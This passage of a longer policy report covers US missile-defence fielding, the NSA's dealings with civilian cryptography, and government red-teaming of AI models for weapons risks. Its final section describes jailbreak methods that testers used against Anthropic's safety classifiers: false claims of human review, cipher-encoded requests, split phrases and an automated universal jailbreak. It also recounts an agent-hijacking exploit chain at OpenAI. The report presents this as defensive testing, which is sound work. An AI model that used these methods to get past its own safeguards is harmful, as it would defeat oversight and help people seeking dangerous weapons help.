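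Space has no air to slow light objects down, so a balloon can travel alongside a heavy warhead as a decoy. Operators plan to fire several interceptors at each missile because they expect some to fail.

### The order to deploy

In 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld reported that the United States had underestimated the missile threat, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. The next year Congress made it national policy to deploy an "effective" defence as soon as technology allowed. The first successful intercept came that October, though data from the test range guided the interceptor close to its target.

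By October 2002, prototype interceptors had hit their targets in five of seven tests, including the last four. On 11 December, a kill vehicle failed to separate from its booster. Five days later, President Bush signed a directive to begin deployment in 2004. The White House's *National Policy on Ballistic Missile Defense* (2002) called the results of recent tests "impressive". The four hits in a row gave that description some support, but none of the tests had used the interceptor design that the Pentagon would deploy.

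In *President Announces Progress in Missile Defense Capabilities* (2002), Bush described the first defences as "modest". The Arms Control Association reported that some Democrats in Congress questioned the system's readiness and the administration's motives. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2004) gave September 2004 as the planned start of fielding, two months before the presidential election. The timing doesn't prove the election set the date, and the directive gave military reasons for acting quickly.

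Rumsfeld, by then defense secretary, had made it easier to move fast by exempting the new Missile Defense Agency in 2002 from the Pentagon's usual process for setting requirements. He argued that nobody yet knew exactly what future threats would look like. The agency could also set its own milestones. Other large weapons programmes generally had to pass a preliminary design review before committing to full-scale development, but SpaceNews reported that the agency planned to commit to one ship-based interceptor more than a year before its review.

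The first interceptors went into silos in Alaska in 2004. On 12 December, The Washington Times (2004) reported that the Pentagon had deployed the missile defence system without a ribbon-cutting ceremony. Three days later, a software problem stopped a test interceptor from launching. In February 2005, another stayed in its silo because a support arm did not retract. The next success in a planned intercept test came in September 2007, nearly five years after the previous one.

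GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*, a 2006 report on the whole missile defence programme, found that the Missile Defense Agency had fielded equipment faster than planned, but had fielded less of it and exceeded its $6.7 billion cost goal by about $1 billion. Because flight tests had been delayed, the agency could not verify how well the equipment worked.

### What the test office could stop

In 1983 Congress created the post of Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), at the Pentagon. The armed services had been testing weapons they wanted to buy, and members of Congress suspected that bad results were not reaching them. By law, the president appoints a civilian director with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss the director but must tell both houses of Congress why. The director reports directly to the defense secretary and Congress, so a programme's managers cannot withhold unfavourable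 findings.

The office has much less power to stop a weapon. The U.S. Code now bars any part of the missile defence system from going beyond low-rate production until initial operational testing is complete, but the part does not have to pass those tests. The rule also does not forbid the Pentagon to put early units on alert, which matters for a system that needs only a few dozen interceptors.

The office can also reject test plans. In December 2024 it disapproved the Missile Defense Agency's master plan because there were too few resources for future flight tests. The agency has since received money to replace an important test ship, which addresses one of the office's main objections. But the office is not an independent safety authority, because it cannot order an interceptor off alert. The Pentagon also cut back the office in 2025.

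The office's influence therefore depends on whether anyone acts on its reports. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2016), the office found in March 2015, more than ten years after deployment, that GMD had shown a partial ability to stop small numbers of simple missiles from North Korea or Iran. But it judged the flight tests "insufficient to demonstrate that an operationally useful defense capability exists", and said it could not quantify the system's effectiveness. Five months later, the Pentagon told Congress that the country's missile defences could protect it from a limited attack by such countries. At that point GMD had never been tested against a target representing an intercontinental missile, or with two interceptors fired at one target.

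The Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system hit its first intercontinental-class target in May 2017. Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat* reported that Vice Admiral Jim Syring, director of the Missile Defense Agency, defended the test as a realistic copy of a threat that worried the agency. A week later, the Pentagon said in a memo that GMD could defend against multiple missiles with basic countermeasures, according to ExecutiveGov.

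DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) finds that GMD has demonstrated that it can defend against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. But it criticises the Missile Defense Agency for often designing flight tests to demonstrate a new feature instead of replicating real combat. In fiscal 2024 the agency stopped funding a simulation that DOT&E considers essential to fully assess the wider missile defence system.

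### Faults in the silos

The agency kept building interceptors while it was still finding faults in them. SpaceNews reported that the first ones needed "extensive and expensive" retrofits, which were still under way in 2012. A second version of the kill vehicle failed both of its flight tests in 2010, but the agency had accepted 12 interceptors carrying it before halting deliveries in 2011. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cites GAO's finding that ten of them would need retrofits. The cost of the flight tests needed to confirm the design rose from $236 million to about $1 billion. The second version first hit a target in June 2014.

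In March 2013 the defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, ordered an increase from 30 interceptors to 44 by the end of 2017. GAO advised the Pentagon to wait for a successful intercept before producing the next upgrade. The Pentagon agreed to keep the new interceptors out of the silos until then, but refused to delay production. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *More Problems with U.S. Missile Defense Interceptors* quotes the Pentagon as saying that waiting "would unacceptably increase the risk to reaching" the target of 44. This time the upgraded interceptor succeeded in the May 2017 test, and the Pentagon met the deadline.

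A planned replacement, the Redesigned Kill Vehicle, went much worse. It reused parts from a ship-based interceptor, and GAO found that warnings about those parts began in May 2010, when experts from Johns Hopkins University briefed the contractor. The agency's engineers tried to enforce requirements that would have meant redesigning the ship-based interceptor. In 2015 the agency waived those requirements because a redesign would have cost too much and caused delays.

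In March 2017 Michael Griffin, a member of a review panel, warned that the schedule for the replacement kill vehicle left too little time to fix problems. The next year he became the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, which gave him the power to stop the programme, a power the Sandia engineers who warned about the SRAM-A never had. He stopped work on the kill vehicle in May 2019 and cancelled it in August, after the agency had spent $1.21 billion.

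The next replacement, the Next Generation Interceptor, also has a deadline, and in 2024 GAO found that the agency planned to overlap design and production again to field it from 2028. The Pentagon's cost office expected 20 interceptors, with test articles and upkeep, to cost more than $17 billion. The Pentagon rejected four of GAO's five recommendations. By August 2026 motor problems had delayed the programme by 18 months, according to *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026).

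### The test record

These figures cover tests in which the Missile Defense Agency tried to hit a target. They combine the agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021), GAO's breakdown by type of kill vehicle, and a successful test in December 2023.

| Interceptor | Years | Tests with a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 1999–2005 | 5 of 9 |
| First operational kill vehicle | 2007–2013 | 2 of 3 |
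| Second version | 2010–2014 | 1 of 3 |
| Upgraded second version | 2017–2019 | 2 of 2 |
| Later upgraded interceptor | 2023 | 1 of 1 |
| **Total** | | **11 of 18** |

The agency's own total was 12 successes out of 19 by August 2021, before the last success. It counts a 2019 test twice because two interceptors took part. It also appears to include a 2006 test that was meant only to collect data, in which the interceptor scored a hit that the test office thought would not have destroyed the warhead. But it leaves out the failed launch of December 2004, which was also a data-collection test.

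Operational versions have therefore hit in six of nine tests. Even if all nine had used the same design, that result would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 93%. Crews also knew a test was coming. According to GAO, by 2020 the agency still needed to try an intercept at night and one against several missiles at once.

Firing several interceptors at each missile helps less when they share a design flaw, as interceptors of the same design can and as the second kill vehicle showed. If each had an independent two-in-three chance of a hit, four would all miss only about once in 81 attempts. But with a hypothetical 20% chance of a hidden flaw that made every interceptor miss, the whole salvo would fail at least 20% of the time, however many were fired. Firing four at each missile would also use up all 44 interceptors against 11 missiles.

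### The case for fielding early

The best argument for fielding the system before operational testing is that the United States had no defence against long-range missiles before 2004, and even an interceptor with a one-in-three chance of saving a city is better than none. Bush argued in his directive that countries such as North Korea wanted missiles for blackmail, and that a defence would make them less confident that their threats would work. An unreliable defence can still have that effect, because an attacker cannot know which missiles will get through.

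North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006 and an intercontinental missile in July 2017, so the threat was real. But the missile test came more than 12 years after GMD entered service. In hindsight, there was time to finish testing the first interceptors before building many more. Officials could not have known in 2002 that they had that time, and the commission's warning gave them a reason not to count on it.

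Defenders also say that people can learn things from fielding a system that they cannot learn from tests. TerraDaily's *Missile Shield Will Grow From Pacific Testbed To Be Finished By 2005* (2002) reported that the Pentagon planned to start with the silos and radars of its Pacific test site and improve them over time. Other missile defences provide good evidence for this argument. Ship-based interceptors and the Army's THAAD system have engaged missiles fired at Israel, and the test office says that studying real-world events has been "highly valuable".

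However, nobody has ever fired a GMD interceptor in combat. Crews have learned to operate and maintain the system, but it was flight tests that exposed the faults in the second kill vehicle. Fielding also competed with testing for money, time and interceptors. GMD has averaged less than one flight test a year, although early plans allowed for up to four. The agency planned to fire two interceptors at one target in 2006 but did not do so until 2019. The National Interest's *Missile Defense in Trouble?* quotes GAO as blaming the delay partly on "fielding priorities".

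The exemptions from normal rules cannot fully explain GMD's troubles. THAAD, which the same agency developed under the same exemptions, hit its targets in all 16 attempts between 2006 and 2021. THAAD's task is easier because it defends against shorter-range missiles. But all those tests used the operational version of its interceptor, whereas GMD entered service before its operational version had hit a target.

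### Unreliability without an accident

The haste over GMD wasted money and left the country with a weaker defence than officials described, but unlike Castle Bravo, it has not injured anyone. An interceptor that doesn't work is harmless in its silo, but a president who trusts it too much might take a bigger risk in a crisis with North Korea. There is no public evidence that this has happened. GMD therefore illustrates the risk of false confidence more than the risk of accidents.

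Elected politicians and their defense secretaries pushed for speed, and some of the strongest objections came from inside the Pentagon. Faults in military AI would probably appear sooner than GMD's did, because people would use it every day, but each use could also cause harm.

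## The National Security Agency and civilian cryptography

Most people rely on cryptography every day, when they log in to a bank or send a private message. Yet its faults can stay hidden for decades, because a spy who uses one to read other people's messages has good reason to keep it secret.

Since its creation in 1952, the NSA has both broken foreign codes and protected the American government's own. It has also advised on ciphers for banks, companies and the public since the 1970s. This dual mandate is awkward because the agency's defenders may want to repair a weakness that its code-breakers want to use.

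### Ciphers, keys and the cost of a search

A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a secret number that controls the scrambling. Designers assume an enemy knows the procedure, so the message's secrecy must depend entirely on the key.

An attacker with no better idea can try every key. A key of *n* bits (ones and zeros) has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the search and eight extra bits multiply it by 256. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent about $250,000 on a machine that tried roughly 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take:

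| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 52 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

An attacker trying possible keys in turn must test half of them, on average, to find the right one. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, which doubles the number of machines the attacker must buy to finish by a given date, and therefore the price. If the price of computing halves every two years, one more bit protects a cipher from an attacker with the same budget for about two more years.

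### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for a cipher that government offices and businesses could both use. IBM offered one, and the bureau, which had little expertise in cryptography, asked the NSA to evaluate the design. In 1977 the bureau published the resulting cipher as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

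DES scrambles 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds. In each round, eight fixed tables replace groups of six bits with groups of four. Neither IBM nor the NSA would explain how the designers had chosen the numbers in the tables, and many outside cryptographers suspected a hidden weakness.

The tables in DES turned out to strengthen it against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that the Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published in 1990. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and tracks how the difference passes through the rounds. If some results appear more often than they would by chance, they reveal information about the key. DES resisted the attack surprisingly well, and even small changes to its tables made it much weaker.

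Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained why in 1994. The IBM team knew about the attack by 1974 and had built the tables to withstand it. The NSA also knew about it. After discussions with the agency, IBM kept its design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed a method that worked against many other ciphers.

According to a declassified NSA history, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the Data Encryption Standard's key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University estimated that a $20 million machine could try every 56-bit key in less than a day. Government experts thought it would cost more and take years to build. On Diffie and Hellman's figures, the machine would have cost about $78,000 for a 48-bit key and about $5 billion for a 64-bit key. A 56-bit key was therefore enough to stop ordinary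 criminals, but perhaps not a government with a large intelligence budget.

NSA officials later used the phrase "nobody but us" for weaknesses they believed only their agency could exploit. The short DES key looks like an early bet that a weakness would stay out of others' reach. That bet failed as computing became cheaper, and in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine found a DES key in 56 hours.

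The public may not have gained from the agency's involvement. According to Coppersmith, IBM found the attack by itself, so without the NSA it might have produced the same tables and a longer key. The agency's own history credits the NSA with a larger role in the tables. In 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had helped indirectly with the tables, but had not tampered with the design. Secrecy also harmed people who used other ciphers, because designers who had never heard of differential cryptanalysis kept publishing ciphers that it could break, including the Japanese cipher FEAL.

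NIST chose the replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), through an open competition that ended in 2000. Rival teams attacked one another's designs in public, and all the keys were at least 128 bits long. The NSA reviewed the finalists but did not control the contest. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack that researchers found with an AI model, but the attack works only on versions of AES with fewer rounds than the full cipher. So far the open process has produced a stronger cipher than the secret one did.

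### The Dual_EC_DRBG random number standard

A strong cipher is useless if an attacker can guess the key, so computers need unpredictable numbers. Most computers start with a little real randomness and use a formula, called a generator, to stretch it into a long stream of numbers. The generator keeps an internal number called its state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate what the generator will produce next, including new keys.

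In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four random number generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It was much slower than the others and relied on two fixed points on an elliptic curve. Nobody had shown publicly how the agency chose those points.

In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft warned fellow cryptographers that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number linking them. With this number and about 32 bytes of output, that person could work out the generator's state. Anyone else would have to solve a mathematical problem that experts considered hopeless. They did not accuse anyone, because they could not tell whether anyone had the number. Choosing new points at random, in public, would have removed the doubt, but NIST kept the old ones in the standard.

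In September 2013, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. They described a programme, costing about $250 million a year, to influence commercial products and make them easier to exploit. The New York Times linked the programme to the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and it later removed it from the standard. Reuters then reported that the security company RSA had received $10 million under an NSA contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

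The evidence for a deliberate back door is strong but circumstantial, because nobody has published the secret number. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, called it regrettable that the agency had kept supporting the generator after the 2007 warning, but he did not admit to a back door.

The generator also gave other attackers an opportunity. Juniper Networks used it in firewalls, with a point the company had chosen itself. In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's code and replaced that point with another, which could have let them read traffic customers thought was private. Juniper announced the discovery only in December 2015.

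### The leaked tool behind WannaCry

The NSA also looks for mistakes in ordinary software. One of its tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. The Washington Post reported that the agency had used the tool for more than five years, and a former employee compared it to "fishing with dynamite".

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained EternalBlue and published it in April 2017. By then the NSA had reportedly warned Microsoft, which had released a patch in March. On 12 May somebody released WannaCry, which locked people's files and demanded payment. EternalBlue let it spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

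The NSA did not launch WannaCry, and the victims had two months to install Microsoft's patch before the attack. But far fewer computers would have been vulnerable if the agency had reported the flaw years earlier. The agency had judged the intelligence worth the risk, and the people who bore much of that risk, such as hospital patients, had no say.

### How the government decides what to disclose

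The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal a software flaw or keep it for spying. The process became widely known after April 2014, when researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in software that protected much of the web. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it, which the agency denied (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). The White House then described some of its criteria for these decisions, and it published the rules in November 2017, six months after the WannaCry ransomware attack.

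An agency that discovers a new flaw must submit it to a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies, including the Commerce, Treasury and State Departments. The members consider how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, whether someone else is likely to find the flaw, and how valuable it is for intelligence. They vote if they cannot agree, and each year they review the flaws they have kept secret.

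This gives civilian departments a say, which they did not have over the DES key. But the NSA runs the board's secretariat, and the rules exempt some flaws the government learns about under confidential agreements. In 2015 the agency said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its own review. That percentage doesn't measure how serious the other 9% were, or how long the agency used any flaw before disclosing it.

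The risk of keeping a flaw secret depends partly on whether others will find it. A 2017 RAND study estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a secret stock of flaws each year. At that rate, a flaw kept for five years has about a 25% chance of being discovered. Other researchers put the yearly rate at 15% or more, which raises the five-year chance to at least 56%. Neither estimate includes theft, which is how EternalBlue became public.

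### December 2026

AI may make rediscovery much more likely. DES and AES require both sides to have the same key already. Strangers on the internet usually agree on one using public-key cryptography, mainly RSA and elliptic curves. These methods depend on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve them, so in 2024 NIST published "post-quantum" standards that use different mathematics. Most organisations expected to have years to switch.

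VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that from the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

On 2 December the NSA (2026) and two other government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum standards. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries were already storing encrypted information to read later. Eight technology companies supported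 the advice. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, told Paoletto that such a warning was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

Officials would not name the affected systems. According to Soghoian, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves, and the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve was "broken". Cryptographers call a system broken when someone finds an attack faster than the best one known, even if the new attack is impractical. The best public attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A hypothetical attack taking 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be 268 million times faster, but would still need about 18 trillion times as many steps as there are DES keys.

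The next day The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays this account and a report that OpenAI had already acted. In mid-November its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

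In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them promptly, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They planned to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years early. They announced no pause and defended testing what their models can do.

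Reports of what happened next conflict. VandeHei wrote on 6 December that the administration had asked for a pause but it was unclear whether every company had agreed. The following day Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, cited a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused work. The NSA was also considering rules that would let it see findings first. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that the rules might require security clearances for sensitive research and make it harder for commercial users of AI to look for weaknesses. On 8 December the agency denied that it was slowing AI, Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

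### Would a pause help?

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports close coordination with national security agencies and careful disclosure when people need time to repair their systems. But she distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing down discovery. People trust a cipher because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. No one can assume that a mathematical idea will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which Fortune disclosed alongside the article.

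Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, argues that preventing researchers from looking for weaknesses may leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. The history of DES partly supports this, because the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for about 16 years but academics found it anyway.

The best argument for a pause is that replacing the internet's cryptography will take years, and a discovery that nobody has made cannot leak in the meantime. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work, and even the NSA has lost secrets, including EternalBlue. If an attack needs computing power that only a few American companies have, waiting until most systems have switched to the new cryptography could prevent real harm.

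The time gained by a pause depends on how soon somebody else would make the same discovery. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, which suggests that it could be soon, but they may not have found the same weaknesses, and they have similar methods and enormous resources. A rival with less computing power might need much longer. Even a successful pause would do little to protect messages that adversaries have already stored, since an attack found in 2030 would still decrypt a message sent today with the old cryptography.

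A narrower restriction seems easier to defend. Companies could test whether a new model can find attacks, report what it finds and keep the details secret for a limited time, without using its full capabilities against cryptography in use. The joint statement describes a similar restriction.

### A conflict of interest, and the case for expertise

Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. The companies say the weaknesses have always existed, and the agency claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States. If it found them earlier and kept them secret, organisations lost years they could have spent planning an orderly switch. There is no public evidence that it did. In 2015 the agency advised government suppliers who had not yet adopted elliptic curves to save their money for post-quantum standards. Some mathematicians wondered what it knew,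 but the threat of quantum computers was reason enough for that advice.

The National Security Agency might have asked for a pause either to protect the public or to keep a secret method of reading foreign messages. Its advice to switch quickly is better evidence that it wanted to protect the public, because an agency that relied on breaking the old cryptography would probably not urge everyone to stop using it. Here the agency seems to have put defence first, and it asked companies to slow down, which is the opposite of what sceptics of national security control would expect.

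Supporters of a role for the NSA answer worries about a conflict of interest by arguing that only such an agency knows enough to help. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis. Codebreakers do learn what makes a code strong, as the DES tables suggest. In January 2020 the agency also told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates, though it could have kept the flaw secret and used it for spying. It has the secure buildings, cleared staff and legal powers to handle such findings. Those powers include a role in designating powerful AI models, which is covered later.

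But the NSA need not make the decision just because its knowledge is needed. NIST is meant to be the civilian counterweight. According to Soghoian, NIST's only statement by 4 December named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private discoveries. Soghoian also understands that the outside experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy. In 2014, a panel reviewing NIST after the Dual_EC_DRBG affair urged it to hire more cryptographers so that it would depend less on the NSA.

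Governments can also assign offensive and defensive work to separate agencies. In 1991 Germany moved the protection of its computer systems out of its foreign intelligence service into a separate civilian office. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended making the NSA's defensive arm a separate agency within the Pentagon. The NSA instead merged its offensive and defensive directorates in 2016, arguing that each needed the other's knowledge, though it created a new cybersecurity directorate three years later.

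Soghoian wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in any decision to keep such a weakness secret. The existing disclosure board includes some, but Soghoian thinks its rules probably don't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. If so, giving the NSA a first look at what AI companies discover would let the agency alone decide how long everyone else waits to learn about it.

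## Government testing of AI models for weapons risks

The NSA's supporters want it involved in AI mainly for its staff's expertise. The same argument applies to testing whether a model would help someone build or use a weapon, which a company often cannot judge alone. These tests provide the best direct evidence that security expertise makes AI safer, though civilian bodies do much of the testing, with help from security agencies.

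### Why some tests need classified knowledge

To find out whether its model could help someone make a nuclear bomb, an AI company needs testers who know where a bomb-maker would get stuck, because a model that only repeats an encyclopaedia adds little danger. The testers also have to know whether the model's answers are right, since a convincing wrong answer might set the bomb-maker back by months. American law keeps most of this knowledge secret, and few AI researchers have the clearance to see it. Even a list of test questions is sensitive, because it shows which facts matter.

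Hacking tests need much less secrecy, because anyone who builds a practice network can see whether a model broke into it. Tests for biological and chemical weapons fall in between, because much of the science is public but the practical obstacles are less widely known.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for American nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet (attacking the model to find out how it fails) in April 2024. NNSA staff worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in one before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's public account of the work does not include the findings.

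### The nuclear classifier

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic began building a classifier as a defence. The program separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy.

According to Anthropic, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might be dangerous, and kept it at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier. The NNSA could not share secrets for testing it, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated artificial ones from them, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, Anthropic adjusted it, and they repeated the process.

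In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, it labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. Its only errors were missed dangerous prompts, which made up 5.2% of the dangerous prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts were dangerous. If there were 300 prompts in all, only about 80 were harmless. With that few, a classifier with a true false alarm rate of almost 4% could still raise no false alarms.

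Even a small false-alarm rate matters because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so someone would have to sort through more than ten false alarms for each real case.

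The classifier raised some false alarms once Anthropic began running it on a share of real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that only discussed those events. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who were sending dangerous prompts without knowing it was running. Anthropic says the classifier works well in practice but gives no detection or false alarm rates for real traffic.

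The NNSA supplied both the list of warning signs and the test prompts, so a high score mostly shows that Anthropic translated the agency's knowledge into software accurately. It is little guide to how the classifier would handle a patient expert who split a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts. Without the NNSA, though, Anthropic would have had to guess which questions mattered, and would probably have blocked more students and missed more of what a bomb-maker needs.

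The NNSA did not need control over Anthropic to achieve this. The company took part voluntarily and runs the classifier itself. It planned to share the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but other companies can decide whether to copy it.

### Attacks on safeguards

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British science department, also test whether a model's protections work. In 2025 both examined the classifiers that Anthropic uses to stop people from getting dangerous help from models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes unusually deep access. The testers received early versions of the classifiers, copies of the models without protections, and lists of known weaknesses. They could also see the classifiers' scores, which showed how close each attack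 had come to succeeding.

In one successful attack, the testers falsely stated in the text that a human had already reviewed it. Other attacks hid requests in ciphers or broke dangerous phrases into harmless-looking pieces. The testers also wrote a program that kept improving a weak attack until it became an effective universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around a model's safety rules.

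Anthropic patched the false-review trick. It made a larger change after the testers found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the classifiers did not recognise them. Anthropic could easily have blocked that one code, but an attacker could have invented another, so it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. This is the clearest public case of government testers causing a developer to change a safeguard, although Anthropic gives no figures for how much harder the new system was to defeat.

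CyberScoop reported that OpenAI also learned of two new vulnerabilities in its systems through its work with NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. OpenAI's engineers first thought the vulnerabilities were "useless" to an attacker because other protections would block an attack. Researchers then combined them with a known method of hijacking AI agents. A skilled attacker could have used the combination to control the computer systems an agent could reach and to impersonate its user on other websites.

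Private experts with the same access might have found many of these faults. Anthropic already pays members of the public to report weaknesses, and values the government teams for their added knowledge of intelligence work and of how attackers behave. The testers have not made any model secure, either. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, AISI's first public review of two years of tests showed that its staff could get round the protections of every system in some way. They had once needed only minutes to find universal jailbreaks, but were now taking longer.

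### Hacking tests

AISI has published more about hacking than about any other weapons risk. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model exploits a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Its harder ones are cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker has to carry out many steps in order.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers the Anthropic model that alarmed governments in April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could do a year earlier. It was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

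A month later AISI tested a newer version. Shah (2026) reported the results in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In December AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far.

| Range | Model | Published | Runs that finished the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
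| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The Zero Energy results are much more reliable, because a model that succeeds 12 times out of 12 probably has a true success rate above 75%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) notes that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

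The early ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had got inside. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Zero Energy has stronger security and that AISI did not plant a way in. AISI designed its harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that, after the results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences immediately.

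AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' hacking safeguards turned off. The results show what a thief could do with stolen weights, or a user could do after defeating the safeguards, not what an ordinary customer can do. Testing does not itself reduce the danger, but it helps if organisations respond by repairing their systems, or if a company delays a release or strengthens its filters.

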